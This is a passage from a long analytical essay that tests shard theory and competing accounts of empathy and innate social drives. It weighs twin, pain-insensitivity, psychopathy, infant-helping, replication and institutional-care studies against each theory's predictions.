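The replies to Miller protect shard theory partly by reducing what it predicts. They make it compatible with low or high heritability, short of the extremes, with heritability that rises with age, and with genetic influence on the structure of the whole cortex. These positions are reasonable, and at least one, Turner's point about mathematics, did not originate as a reply to Miller. But a theory compatible with a heritability of 20 per cent or 80 per cent gains no support when the figure turns out to be 50. Pope's guess of about half doesn't change this, because he did not derive it from the theory, and it matches the average for human traits.

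The replies leave the theory with some content, because it still claims that genes affect concern for others by changing what a child finds rewarding, how she learns, or what happens to her. Learned pointers could undermine even this claim. If every inborn response to an expected sensation counts as part of shard theory, it differs little from a theory of inborn sympathy. To distinguish the two, Pope and Turner would have to say which pointers they allow.

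If genes work mainly by making rewards more or less effective, the genetic variance in concern should depend on how often reward has followed helping. In the model above, this variance is n²G, so doubling the number of rewarded acts should quadruple it. If sympathy matures by itself, the genetic variance should stay about the same.

Researchers could test this with several thousand pairs of young twins in nurseries. They would randomly choose half of the nurseries to greet every act of helping with smiles and thanks, while the others kept to their usual routine. A year later, they would measure each child's concern for someone who could not reward them. They would need to compare genetic variance rather than heritability, because heritability also depends on how much the children's environments vary. If the smiles and thanks doubled the number of helpful acts for which children were rewarded,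 a genetic variance of 4 in the ordinary nurseries should correspond to about 16 in the others. In practice the increase would be smaller, since children also receive rewards at home, so shard theorists would have to commit to a minimum increase in advance.

Equal genetic variance in the two groups would count against the theory, provided that the new routine had increased the rewards and the test left room for the kindest children to score higher. If the children in the chosen nurseries had also become kinder on average, they would still have learned something from reward, but the inherited differences between them would need another explanation.

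## Whether caring needs an innate social drive

An experiment that rewards children with smiles and thanks tests shard theory only if concern for others grows from rewards like these. If the children became no kinder, a defender could say that the real reward was a hug, or the relief when a sibling stopped crying. In the discussion under Pope and Turner's 2022 essay, one reader suggested that people treat each other well because society gives them feedback they have to follow. Byrnes answered that high-functioning sociopaths live in the same society and don't end up caring about others. He thought that inborn rewards must play a big role, so he wanted someone to name them before he judged the theory.

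The existence of sociopaths doesn't refute shard theory, because two people in one society can have different reinforcement histories, and Pope allows inborn rewards to vary. A callous boy who grew up among kind people might have found smiles unrewarding, or his family might have seldom smiled at him. But the theory doesn't specify which rewards lead people to care about others, so it gives no reason to check either possibility.

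Once a theorist names the reward that would teach people to care about others, researchers can test the claim by Meehl's standard. They can also look for people who have never been able to receive that reward and check whether they care about others.

An innate social drive is inborn reward circuitry that responds to other people's states or attitudes rather than to one's own bodily needs. Pope and Turner's smile detector fits this definition, though it is very crude. They differ from Byrnes mainly over how much social circuitry people are born with. A third view is that basic empathy needs no inborn social circuitry.

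### Empathy as a by-product

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy arises by default in brains like ours. The brain has a few simple inborn rewards but can represent a vast number of situations, most of which the person has never experienced. To plan, it has to estimate how rewarding an unfamiliar situation would be. It does this with what Millidge calls a reward model, which learns from situations the person has experienced and generalizes to similar ones.

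The brain uses many of the same concepts to represent one's own pain and another person's pain. To keep the two wholly separate, it would have to learn every concept twice, once for oneself and once for everyone else. A reward model that has learned to avoid one's own pain may therefore also treat someone else's as bad, even if every inborn reward is selfish.

A small example, which is not Millidge's, shows how this could work. Suppose a baby's reward model adds two numbers, one for "there is a hug" and one for "it is happening to me". She has received many hugs, each worth 1 unit of reward, but has never seen anyone hug someone else. If both numbers start at 0 and rise equally, they stop at 0.5 each, because they then add up to the correct reward of 1. When she first sees her father hug her brother, only the first number applies, so her reward model predicts 0.5 and she likes what she sees.

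Millidge infers that empathy should be common among mammals and stronger towards those who resemble us. The evidence he cites includes rats that stop pulling a lever for food when pulling it also gives another rat a painful shock. He also thinks evolution has reshaped this basic empathy, sometimes by suppressing it towards rivals and outsiders. The account can therefore explain favouritism towards one's own group, but competing accounts explain it too.

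### Tofu and feta

Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, objects that further learning would soon remove the effect. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may feel positive about feta when she first sees it, but after one bite she will judge it by its own taste. Byrnes thinks people should likewise learn to value "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" separately, because only the first fills my stomach and adults don't confuse the two.

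In the baby example, her reward model predicts 0.5 when her father hugs her brother, but she receives 0. The error lowers the number for hugs. Her own hugs are still worth 1, so the number for "it is happening to me" rises to compensate. After enough hugs of both kinds, the number for hugs reaches 0 and the number for "it is happening to me" reaches 1, and she no longer cares whether anyone hugs her brother. Byrnes accepts that babies may briefly have this sort of empathy, but he doubts it would last five minutes.

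Several readers defended some version of the by-product view. One argued that if sliding a fork into tofu feels good, it's reasonable to expect that sliding one into feta will too. Byrnes agreed, but only if the pleasure comes from the feel of the fork sliding in. If it comes from the taste, how the fork goes in is irrelevant. Likewise, a punch is bad for me because it hurts, and I don't feel that pain when the punch lands on Ahmed.

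Another reader argued that the easiest way to predict other people is to simulate them with our own minds, which stirs up some of the same feelings. Byrnes accepts that we simulate others, but not that doing so makes us want to help them. A third reader gave a good example in his support: this reader feels glee when imagining an opponent's dismay at a last-minute comeback in a strategy game.

Adults still wince when they see someone take a punch to the stomach, even though it never hurts them. Byrnes replied that tensing one's stomach takes almost no effort. If a flash of movement has a 2 per cent chance of being a blow, flinching every time means about 50 flinches for each blow, which is worthwhile. The brain should therefore be slow to unlearn the flinch. This may explain a wince, but people sometimes make drastic changes to their lives for others, and the brain should quickly correct a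 mistake with such large consequences.

Byrnes had already raised the objection in a comment on Millidge's essay, and Millidge conceded part of it, writing that people do lose much of their empathy with age and repeated exposure. Where empathy lasts, he suggested, the brain may check whether the feeling concerns a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or penalty. That would solve the problem, because the prediction would no longer be wrong. But it would also bring Millidge's account of lasting empathy much closer to Byrnes's, because a mechanism that rewards me when my friend is happy is an innate social drive unless I learned it, and if I learned it, something must have rewarded the learning.

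### Whether the objection reaches shard theory

Byrnes also rejects the idea that kindness is a habit left over from times when it was useful. As a child he didn't drive, because it was illegal and dangerous, but once he was old enough he started without hesitation. He argues that someone who had been kind only for the sake of food and safety would stop being kind just as easily. Matthew Barnett, who joined the discussion, thought people turn useful rules of conduct into moral principles and so keep them when circumstances change. Byrnes answered that it is useful to wear comfortable shoes, yet nobody feels wicked for wearing tight ones. Barnett clarified that he meant only some rules, perhaps those that adults teach as moral or that earn other people's trust.

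Pope and Turner's account is less vulnerable than the habit story, because a smile is a social reward that continues into adulthood. But they expect a child-shard to favour children's good even when no smile will follow. If each unrewarded act of help counted as an error, a donor who gave anonymously year after year would gradually learn to help only people who could smile at him. To avoid this prediction, Pope and Turner must assume either that credit assignment leaves a shard largely intact when no reward comes, or that enough smiles come on other occasions to maintain it. One could test either auxiliary assumption by measuring how fast unrewarded helping fades.

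### A circuit for other people's feelings

Byrnes's own proposal is more complicated. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, starts from the same picture of a cortex that learns its concepts from scratch, and tries to work out how inborn circuits could still respond to what someone else feels. His answer has several steps:

1. Crude detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus respond to human faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. Any of them can set off a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of the same species.
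2. Other parts of the brain learn to predict this signal, so it also occurs when we merely think about someone. In the same way, people who fear spiders feel uneasy when told that one is behind them.
3. The signal briefly draws attention away from our own bodily sensations. For a fraction of a second, any feeling represented in the cortex is one we associate with the other person, such as the stress of a boss who looks harassed.
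4. Predictors that learned from our own feelings now respond to that feeling. They learn only while we attend to our own bodies, so this moment doesn't teach them to stop. That is how the circuit escapes the tofu objection.
5. Another inborn signal registers whether the person is a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's distress unpleasant, while for an enemy the effects are reversed.

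Byrnes adds that the response is stronger when the encounter feels important. He draws diagrams rather than writing an equation, but the idea is roughly

reward = f × a × p,

where f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, a is the importance of the encounter, and p is how pleased the other person seems. If a friend is miserable (p = −1) and the encounter is moderately important (a = 0.5), the result is −0.5, which gives us a reason to help. If an enemy is equally miserable, it is 0.5, and we enjoy it.

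The same circuit could make people want others to like them. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact with us is usually thinking about us, so we would learn to value their being pleased with us in particular. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, yet react readily to people at the edge of their vision. This would give them a weaker wish for admiration but fairly typical compassion. He later named these two drives Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) traces Sympathy Reward from compassion to dehumanization.

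Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the learned predictors, but he calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The latest preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. But the proposal weakens Pope and Turner's argument from information inaccessibility, because it doesn't require any of its circuits to locate the concept of a person in the cortex.

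The step involving enemies also separates Byrnes from Pope and Turner. If a smile detector triggers reward, a rival's smile should be at least slightly rewarding. In 2006, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned 32 people while they watched others receive painful shocks. Some of the people shocked had just played a game fairly, and others unfairly. When an unfair player received a shock, the men showed less of the usual response to another's pain and more activity in a region linked to reward. Byrnes's circuit implies something like this, though the women showed no such increase in reward activity. A shard theorist would have to say that the men had learned to enjoy seeing cheats punished, which is quite possible, since children often hear people cheer when a villain is punished.

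### Four groups of people

The accounts disagree about what people need to start caring about others, so people who have always lacked one of those things could help distinguish between the accounts. The table gives each account's most natural prediction for four such groups. Neither Pope and Turner nor Millidge nor Byrnes has committed to all the predictions listed for their account.

| Group | Smile detector | Learned reward model | Byrnes's circuit |
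|---|---|---|---|
| Blind from birth | Much less concern, unless sounds or touch also bring reward | Normal concern | Normal concern, because voices and touch also trigger it |
| Unable to feel pain | Normal concern | Little concern for others' pain, normal concern for other troubles | A weaker response to injuries, a normal one to visible distress |
| Psychopathic traits | Smiles bring little reward or attract little attention | Poor learning from one's own rewards and penalties too | Normal responses to one's own pain, weak ones to other people's |
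| Facial paralysis | Normal concern, if others smile at them as usual | Normal concern | Normal concern |

### Blindness and facial paralysis

If only the sight of a smile brought reward, people blind from birth should care much less about others. Everyday experience suggests that they don't, though that isn't a controlled comparison. Studies of blind people suggest that voices and touch might replace the sight of a smile. Selma Fraiberg, who followed ten babies blind from birth in the 1960s and 1970s, found that they smiled at their parents' voices, and more reliably when someone bounced or tickled them. In 2021, Pablo Arias and colleagues reported that adults blind from birth tend to smile when they hear a smile in someone's speech.

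Pope and Turner could thus replace the smile detector with a set of detectors for smiles, warm voices and touch. The change is reasonable, but it would make their account more like Byrnes's, which starts with detectors for faces, voices and touch. It would also make their account harder to refute, because few people have lacked all three. Neither Fraiberg nor Arias measured how much blind people help others, so their results show only that substitutes for a visible smile are available.

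Turner had cited the unusual layout of blind people's brains as evidence against the idea that genes could find the concept of a person in a fixed place. But in 2009, Marina Bedny and colleagues scanned people blind from birth as they listened to stories about what characters believed, and found that they used the same brain regions as sighted people. This makes blindness a poor example for Turner's argument, though a region holds far more than one concept, so genes might still be unable to find the concept of a person within it.

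People with Möbius syndrome are usually born unable to move much of their face. Some psychologists have proposed that we recognize feelings by slightly copying other people's expressions. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto tested this in 2010 by showing photographs of faces to 37 people with the syndrome and 37 without it. The two groups recognized emotions about equally well. This counts against theories that rely on facial copying, but it is consistent with all three accounts in the table, because caring doesn't depend on facial movement in any of them.

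The children of people with facial paralysis would be a better test of the smile detector. A baby whose main caregiver can't smile sees fewer smiles. If smiles matter more than voices and touch, the baby should be slower to show concern for others, at least until she spends more time with people who can smile.

### People who cannot feel pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. If the by-product view is right, they have no experience of pain to teach them that it is bad, so other people's pain shouldn't trouble them much.

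Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 such patients in 2006. The patients estimated the pain in spoken descriptions of painful events much like other people did, and they recognized pain in faces about as readily as the comparison group. But when they watched film clips of injuries in which nobody grimaced or cried out, their pain ratings were lower and more variable, and they found the clips less unpleasant. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also judged others' pain to be greater, but the comparison group showed no such relationship.

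In 2009, Danziger's team scanned 13 patients while they looked at photographs of injuries and of faces in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which usually respond both to one's own pain and to other people's, responded normally.

These results are difficult for both of the simpler accounts. People who have never felt pain can evidently respond to it in others, so on the by-product view, the patients must be generalizing from different experiences, such as fear or grief. That may be true, but it requires a burnt hand to resemble grief closely enough for the feeling to carry over, and nobody specified in advance how close a resemblance that takes. The film clips are a problem for the smile-detector account. Nobody in them had a visible expression, so if that account were right, the clips should have moved both groups about equally. Ignorance of what hurts probably doesn't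 explain the difference, because the patients had judged the spoken descriptions normally. Having felt pain seems to add something to people's response to it in others.

Byrnes's circuit fits both findings fairly well. Patients who have been afraid, hungry or sad have felt plenty of displeasure from which the predictors could learn, and a face in pain looks displeased. A cut finger seen without a face gives the predictors much less information. But Byrnes wrote long after these studies and didn't derive their results, so the fit is a retrodiction, and it depends on auxiliary assumptions that someone else had to choose.

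Experiments that temporarily change people's pain support the same conclusion. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave a fake painkiller to some of the 102 people in an experiment. It reduced their own pain and also how much pain they thought another person was in. In a second experiment, with 50 people, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed both effects. People's experience of their own pain therefore affects how they see other people's, at least in the moment. This supports the by-product view and Byrnes's circuit over an account based on smiles alone, but it doesn't show whether people who feel less pain also help less.

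### Psychopathic traits

Millidge thinks psychopathy is a general fault in learning about reward, with a lack of empathy as one result. He notes that psychopaths also tend to have blunted emotions, take reckless risks and learn poorly from punishment. If he is right, their responses to their own pain should be abnormal too.

Jean Decety and colleagues tested something close to this in 2013 with 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high on the standard checklist for psychopathy. The men looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. The high scorers' brains responded much as expected when they imagined the injury was their own, but abnormally when they imagined it happening to someone else. The higher a man scored on the emotional traits of psychopathy, the weaker his response to another person's pain in the insula and amygdala. Millidge could answer that these men's reward models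 work for themselves but fail to generalize to others, though he would then have to explain why they fail there in particular.

Another experiment suggests the problem is partly one of attention. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed films of hands stroking, hitting or pushing each other away to 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men. When simply watching, the offenders had less activity than the other men in brain regions that respond to one's own touch and movement. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. We would expect this if the offenders can simulate other people's feelings but don't do so spontaneously. In Byrnes's terms, the sight of another person would not capture their attention or arouse them enough.

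Shard theorists could also explain psychopathy by a weak reward. In 2017, Elizabeth O'Nions and colleagues played recordings of laughter to 62 boys with disruptive behaviour and 30 without. The disruptive boys who were also callous reported less desire to join in. If laughter and smiles had never meant much to these boys, they would have had few of the rewards from which a child-shard could grow. But their indifference to laughter might equally result from not caring about people. To find out which comes first, researchers need to study younger children. Rachael Bedford and colleagues studied 213 babies and reported in 2015 that those with a weaker preference for following a face over a ball at five weeks seemed more callous at two and a half. This result is consistent with both Byrnes's account and that of Pope and Turner, who suppose that people are born with a tendency to look at faces.

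The strongest evidence for reinforcement comes from an adoption study. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adopted children and their biological and adoptive mothers. Children whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, despite having little or no contact with those mothers. But children whose adoptive mothers gave more praise and other positive reinforcement at 18 months were less callous, and high levels of it offset the inherited risk. Shared genes can't explain the link between adoptive mothers' reinforcement and children's callousness. However, toddlers who are already callous may receive less praise as a result, and the researchers measured praise in general, not praise for helping.

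Byrnes can also explain the result. Praise might lead a child to see people as friends, and the circuit he proposes would then make their happiness rewarding. A study could distinguish the two explanations by comparing children whose parents praise only helping with children whose parents praise them equally often for unrelated things, such as building towers. Shard theory implies that the children praised for helping should care more about others. If praise works only by leading children to see people as friends, both groups should care about others to a similar degree.

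### How much a named reward would settle

Suppose shard theorists listed five possible rewards: seeing smiles, hearing laughter, hearing warm voices, feeling friendly touch, and hearing someone stop crying. A defender who could choose any combination of them would have 31 versions of the theory. If people blind from birth cared as much as anyone else, that would refute only the version in which smiles are the sole reward. If people born both deaf and blind came to care normally, that would refute all 15 versions without touch. A theorist who had committed to one version beforehand could not switch to another after it was refuted.

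Byrnes has a similar problem, because he leaves it to other, unspecified instincts to determine who counts as a friend. If a man helps a stranger, one can say that his brain registered the stranger as a friend, and if he enjoys the stranger's misfortune, that it registered an enemy. Byrnes does at least suggest a way to look for his circuit without observing anyone's kindness. Researchers would find an inborn face detector, trace the cells it sends signals to, and study them one by one. He also admits that rats which free trapped companions may not need his circuit, because a happy squeak might be rewarding in itself. This explanation is like the smile detector, but in rats researchers can control what an animal hears from birth.

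Naming the reward makes shard theory's predictions about groups much easier to test, but it helps less with predictions about individuals. Even a theorist who knew that smiles were the reward would have needed their histories, a rule for credit assignment and a measure of similarity to predict how Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan would differ.

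## What experiments with children show

Researchers can observe part of a toddler's reinforcement history because it is short, and they can change it slightly by thanking one child for her help and not another. If Pope and Turner are right about altruism, children should start helping only after someone has rewarded them for something similar, and more reward should lead to more help.

### Helping a stranger at eighteen months

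In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello presented 24 children aged 18 months with ten situations in which an adult they barely knew needed help. In one, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and couldn't reach it. In another, he bumped into the closed doors of a cupboard with his arms full of magazines. He looked only at the peg or the cupboard for ten seconds, then began to glance at the child, and after another ten seconds said what the problem was. In the control version of the peg task, he threw the peg on the floor deliberately. All but two children helped at least once, mostly within the first ten seconds, although he gave them no praise or reward. On six of the ten tasks, they acted significantly more often when he needed help than in the control version. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, which reviews this research, reports that some children help spontaneously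 at 14 months.

A child of 18 months has already had a lot of practice at helping, though many psychologists thought this was too early for children to have learned it. In 2015, Audun Dahl reported observations of infants at home in two American samples. The infants often joined in with chores, and their families commonly encouraged them beforehand and thanked or praised them afterwards. If a family thanks a girl just three times a day for handing something over, starting on her first birthday, her helping will have been reinforced about 540 times by 18 months.

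Shard theory would therefore have predicted that most of these children would help, at least with tasks like the ones they knew from home. If they had all ignored the dropped peg, a defender could have said that 18 months was too young for a strong shard to have formed, or that a stranger in a laboratory was too unlike a parent in the kitchen. If Warneken and Tomasello had known which kinds of help each child's family had rewarded, they could have checked whether a child who often handed things over at home, but had never opened a door for anyone, helped with the peg but not with the cupboard.

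Comforting is harder to explain by rewards for past help. In *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, Nichols recounts cases collected by his fellow philosopher Lawrence Blum. A girl of 12 months fetched a cup for a crying friend, and a boy of 15 months brought his crying friend a teddy bear and security blanket of his own. The boy had presumably stopped crying many times when someone gave him the bear. But that would have rewarded him for receiving it, so credit assignment would have had no act of giving to strengthen. A shard theorist would need to find earlier occasions on which he had comforted someone, or borrow Millidge's idea that what we learn about our own distress carries over to other people's.

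Nichols instead proposes a system called the Concern Mechanism, which motivates us to help once we recognize that someone is distressed. He doubts that we help merely because we catch the other person's distress and want to stop feeling it, since we could often do that by leaving. In experiments by Daniel Batson, adults could take some of a woman's electric shocks for her. Those who felt little empathy for her helped much less when they could easily leave, but those who felt a lot of empathy helped just as often either way. One could run a similar experiment with toddlers by leaving the door open to a quiet room full of toys.

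Toddlers also respond to people who show no feeling. In an experiment that Amrisha Vaish and colleagues published in 2009, children aged 18 and 25 months watched one adult destroy or take away another adult's things, such as a drawing she had made. The victim kept a neutral face. These children looked more concerned than others who had watched a similar but harmless act, and they later helped the victim more. Shard theory relies on a smile detector, but it can accommodate this result because Pope and Turner expect a child-shard to outgrow the smiles that formed it. If the children had been indifferent, Pope and Turner could have said that the shard had not outgrown the smiles yet.

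A child who helps only to get thanks should want to be the one who helps. In 2012, Robert Hepach and colleagues measured the pupils of two-year-olds, which widen with physiological arousal, as the children watched an adult who needed something he couldn't reach. Their pupils stayed wider if nobody helped him, but shrank about equally whether they helped him themselves or someone else did. The children thus seem to have wanted the adult to be helped, no matter who helped him. This supports Pope and Turner's claim that people come to value things in the world and not the reward itself. It would support a theory of inborn sympathy just as much, because the researchers did not examine how the children came to want this.

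### When rewards reduce helping

In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello reported a result that seems to contradict reinforcement directly. An adult repeatedly dropped things, and 20-month-olds handed them back. Some children received a small toy each time, some received praise, and some got no response. In a second phase, no child received anything. The children who had been given toys now helped in little more than half of the trials, while the other two groups helped in over four-fifths. In 2016, Julia Ulber and colleagues reported a similar result with three-year-olds, who shared less after receiving material rewards for sharing.

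In the formula with reward and similarity, every toy adds to a child's tendency to help, so the children who received toys should have helped the most, but they helped less than children who had received nothing. If credit assignment strengthened thoughts about toys instead of thoughts about helping, as a defender might say, that would explain why the toys added nothing but not why the children helped less, since whatever originally made them hand things back should still have been there.

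Disappointment is a better explanation. The children had come to expect a toy, and getting none may have felt like a penalty for helping. If so, they should have helped as readily as the others on the first trial of the second phase, when they still expected a toy, and less readily afterwards. Researchers could look for this pattern in future versions of the experiment. A drop on the first trial would rule out disappointment.

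Proponents have replied, in general terms on LessWrong, that the effect of a reward depends on why the person thinks it came. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* explains the 2008 and 2016 results this way. A child who receives a toy straight after helping may conclude that she helped for the toy, and then see no reason to help when there is no toy. Psychologists call this the overjustification hypothesis. The article contrasts these results with an experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after adults had promised them a reward. According to the article, the results differ because these children knew about the reward before helping, while those in the earlier studies received it afterwards.

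However, the two kinds of experiment also measured helping at different times. The promised reward was still available when the four- and five-year-olds helped, while Warneken and Tomasello counted how often children helped after they stopped receiving toys. A 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper and colleagues suggests that this is the more important difference. They studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate for drawing, gave others one as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the other two groups. So promising a reward can increase an activity while the reward is available and reduce it later.

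Lepper's experiment is good evidence that beliefs matter, because the promised and the surprise certificates were identical. It is less clear that beliefs explain the behaviour of 20-month-olds. In a 1979 study by Cathleen Smith and colleagues, seven- and eight-year-olds who were paid for helping tended to say they had helped for the money, while those who were praised more often said they wanted to help. A 20-month-old can't say why she helped and may not have a view about it.

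A child's history also seems to affect how she responds to a reward. Richard Fabes and colleagues found in 1989 that rewards reduced schoolchildren's later helping, particularly when their mothers liked using rewards. The result fits shard theory's emphasis on reinforcement history, but nobody had derived it from the theory. If rewards had instead reduced helping less in those children, one could have said that they were used to receiving rewards.

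Researchers could test the reply about beliefs by establishing what the children believe before measuring the effect. They might give four-year-olds a sticker after each act of help, telling half of them that it was payment for helping and the other half that a machine gave one to everybody every few minutes. After asking each child why the stickers came, they would stop giving them and count how often the child helped. If the reply is right, helping should fall among the children who thought the stickers were payment and stay about the same among the rest. If helping fell equally in both groups, a shard theorist could no longer attribute the decline to the children's beliefs.

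The praised children matter more for Pope and Turner's account than those given toys, because praise usually comes with a smile. Praise didn't increase helping in the 2008 experiment, but the children who got no response already helped so often that there was little room for an increase. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether smiles teach children to help.

### Changing what happens to a child

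Younger infants help less, so their helping has more room to increase. In 2017, Dahl and colleagues published an experiment with 69 infants between 13 and 18 months old. All had several chances to help an adult with simple tasks, but only half received encouragement and praise. Among those younger than 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more on several later trials without encouragement. For the older infants, encouragement made no difference.

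This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that reward teaches infants to help. A reinforcement account would have predicted the increase in younger infants and its persistence. Its defenders could explain the result for older infants by saying that they had already learned to help at home. But if only the older infants had improved, defenders could have said that the younger ones lacked the world model needed to connect the praise with the help.

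Dahl and colleagues also gave infants both encouragement and praise, which a test of shard theory needs to separate. Encouragement comes before an act and shows the infant what the adult wants, while praise comes after it and could reinforce it. An infant who already wanted to please or help people, but did not understand the task, would have helped more with encouragement alone. An experiment could give some infants only encouragement and others only praise. Pope and Turner's account implies that praise alone should increase helping on later trials.

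*Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* argues that helping develops through social interaction, and cites evidence that caregivers' encouragement and praise early in the second year affect how much children help, both then and later. By the age of two, encouragement may hardly matter. In 2013, Warneken and Tomasello gave 24-month-olds a chance to help a stranger while a parent was out of the room, sat passively, pointed out the problem, encouraged the child or ordered her to help. The children helped about equally often in all five cases. This result doesn't contradict shard theory, because a shard can persist without further reward, but a large effect of encouragement wouldn't have contradicted it either.

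Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck (2014) changed children's experience without rewarding any help. In their first study, one- and two-year-olds either played a reciprocal game with an adult, such as rolling a ball back and forth, or played alongside the adult, who was equally friendly but had a separate set of toys. When the adult then needed help reaching some objects, the children who had played the reciprocal game helped much more. In a second study, children who had played the reciprocal game also gave more help to an adult they hadn't played with.

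Byrnes could say that playing together marks someone as a friend, but he would have to explain why the effect extended to the second adult. A shard theorist might point out that a child who rolls a ball to an adult gets it back, which rewards her for passing things to people. Handing over a dropped object is quite similar. If the game had made no difference, the shard theorist could have said that a few minutes of play were too little to change a tendency built up over months.

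An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing the ball game with a reciprocal game in which nothing changes hands, such as taking turns to clap. If reward for passing things caused the effect, children should hand over more objects after the ball game than after the clapping game. If a sense of partnership caused it, the two games should have similar effects.

### Whether babies prefer helpers

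In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept slipping back. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. People who believe the moral sense is inborn have often cited this result, because six-month-olds have had little opportunity to learn about helping.

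A much larger study did not find the preference. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results of ManyBabies 4, a preregistered replication by 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49 per cent of those who saw the social version chose the helper, about what random choice would produce. The researchers concluded that the preference in this hill scenario is weaker than earlier estimates, appears later, or doesn't exist.

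Research since then has not settled the matter. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) tested five-day-old babies. They were shown two looping videos side by side, one of a ball pushing another up a slope (helping) and one of a ball pushing another down (hindering). Fourteen of the 18 newborns looked longer at the helping video, for about 46 seconds on average compared with 30 for the hindering video. In a preregistered replication with 18 more babies, 14 also looked longer at the helping video.

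Newborns have had almost no time to learn in five days, so this result is the hardest in the field to explain for anyone who thinks that all social preferences come from experience. But the samples are small, and the comparison with non-social films is imperfect. In the non-social films, the pushed ball never moved by itself. Newborns who watched them showed no overall preference, but in the first trial they looked longer at the ball going down (about 23 seconds against 13), so the direction of movement may have affected them too. Geraci and colleagues had planned to replicate this condition as well, but the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns.

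*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) reports three preregistered online experiments with 141 infants in total. The infants watched puppet shows in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. In one experiment, they looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. In the other two, some of the puppets behaved out of character once. When the odd act came after four consistent ones, there was mixed evidence that infants preferred the more helpful puppet. When it came first, there was no evidence of this. People are seldom perfectly consistent, so even if infants do prefer helpers, that preference may not help them much in choosing whom to trust.

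Woo and colleagues mention several failed replications, including ManyBabies 4, but cite a meta-analysis that includes those failures and still finds an overall preference. According to Episode 32 of the podcast *It's Innate*, Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

The null result of ManyBabies 4 counts against theories of inborn social evaluation to the extent that they predicted a preference. It gives shard theory little support, because a shard theorist could have explained either result. A preference at six months could have come from being fed and comforted by helpful people, and its absence could mean that the infant hadn't yet learned to connect those experiences with a wooden shape. A theory of inborn sympathy is also compatible with the result, because sympathy might mature in the second year, just as teeth and walking appear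 some time after birth.

If the newborn result holds up, Pope and Turner could treat it as an inborn bias in attention, like the tendency to look at large eyes. But a detector that distinguishes helping from hindering would have to represent one ball as trying to go somewhere and another as helping it. Such a detector would be much more elaborate than a smile detector, which would weaken their claim that the inborn circuitry is simple.

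### Deprivation in Bucharest

No experimenter could ethically raise children without affection, but many children in Romanian institutions received very little. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 institutionalized children, aged between 6 and 31 months, to foster families that the project recruited and supported. The others received the usual care, at a time when Bucharest had hardly any foster families.

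Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 on callousness in these children at about age 12. Children who had spent time in institutions were more callous on average than children who had always lived with their families. Boys assigned to foster care were less callous than boys assigned to the usual care, but the assignment made no clear difference for girls. Because the children were assigned at random, genes are unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups of boys.

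Shard theory would have predicted that foster care helps, since children in an institution have fewer adults to smile at them when they do something kind. But the theory gives no reason to expect the benefit only in boys. A defender could suggest that girls in the institutions received more smiles than boys did, from staff or from each other. If foster care had made no difference to anyone, the defender could have said that the important shards formed before the children moved.

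Humphreys and colleagues also examined why foster care made boys less callous. Caregivers' responses to a child's distress helped to account for the effect, but their warmth did not. This is a problem for the explanation based on smiles, because smiling is part of warmth. An adult who picks up a crying boy isn't rewarding him for helping anyone. Perhaps adults who respond to distress also notice and reward kindness, but the finding fits more directly with a theory that children learn the value of comfort by being comforted. The study did not randomly assign caregivers' behaviour, so neither explanation is secure.

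The timing of foster care may matter too. In a 2012 study by Alisa Almas and colleagues, teachers rated the social skills of eight-year-olds. They rated children who had entered foster care before 20 months of age no differently from children who had never lived in an institution, and gave lower ratings to those who had entered later. This could be evidence that early reinforcement events matter most, but a theory on which inborn sympathy needs a normal childhood to mature would make the same prediction, because institutions also deprived children of conversation, play and a stable caregiver.

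### Helping in Uganda and Britain

Families in different countries get children to help in very different ways. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) studied 273 mothers and their 16-month-olds in rural Uganda, a Ugandan city, and a small British city and the towns around it. Each mother asked her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box. The researchers rated how insistent she was and how much she pleaded and explained. In a separate test, an experimenter dropped cups, a bottle and its lid, which gave the child five chances to help. The experimenter never thanked the child, to avoid encouraging more helping. The researchers repeated this test at 22 months with the 221 children who returned.

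The Ugandan mothers were more insistent, and the British mothers did nearly all the pleading and explaining. Across all three places, children with more insistent mothers helped the experimenter more. Each extra point on the four-point insistence scale multiplied the odds of helping by about 1.5. Pleading and explaining made no detectable difference among the British children, although an earlier study found that it predicted helping in urban Germany.

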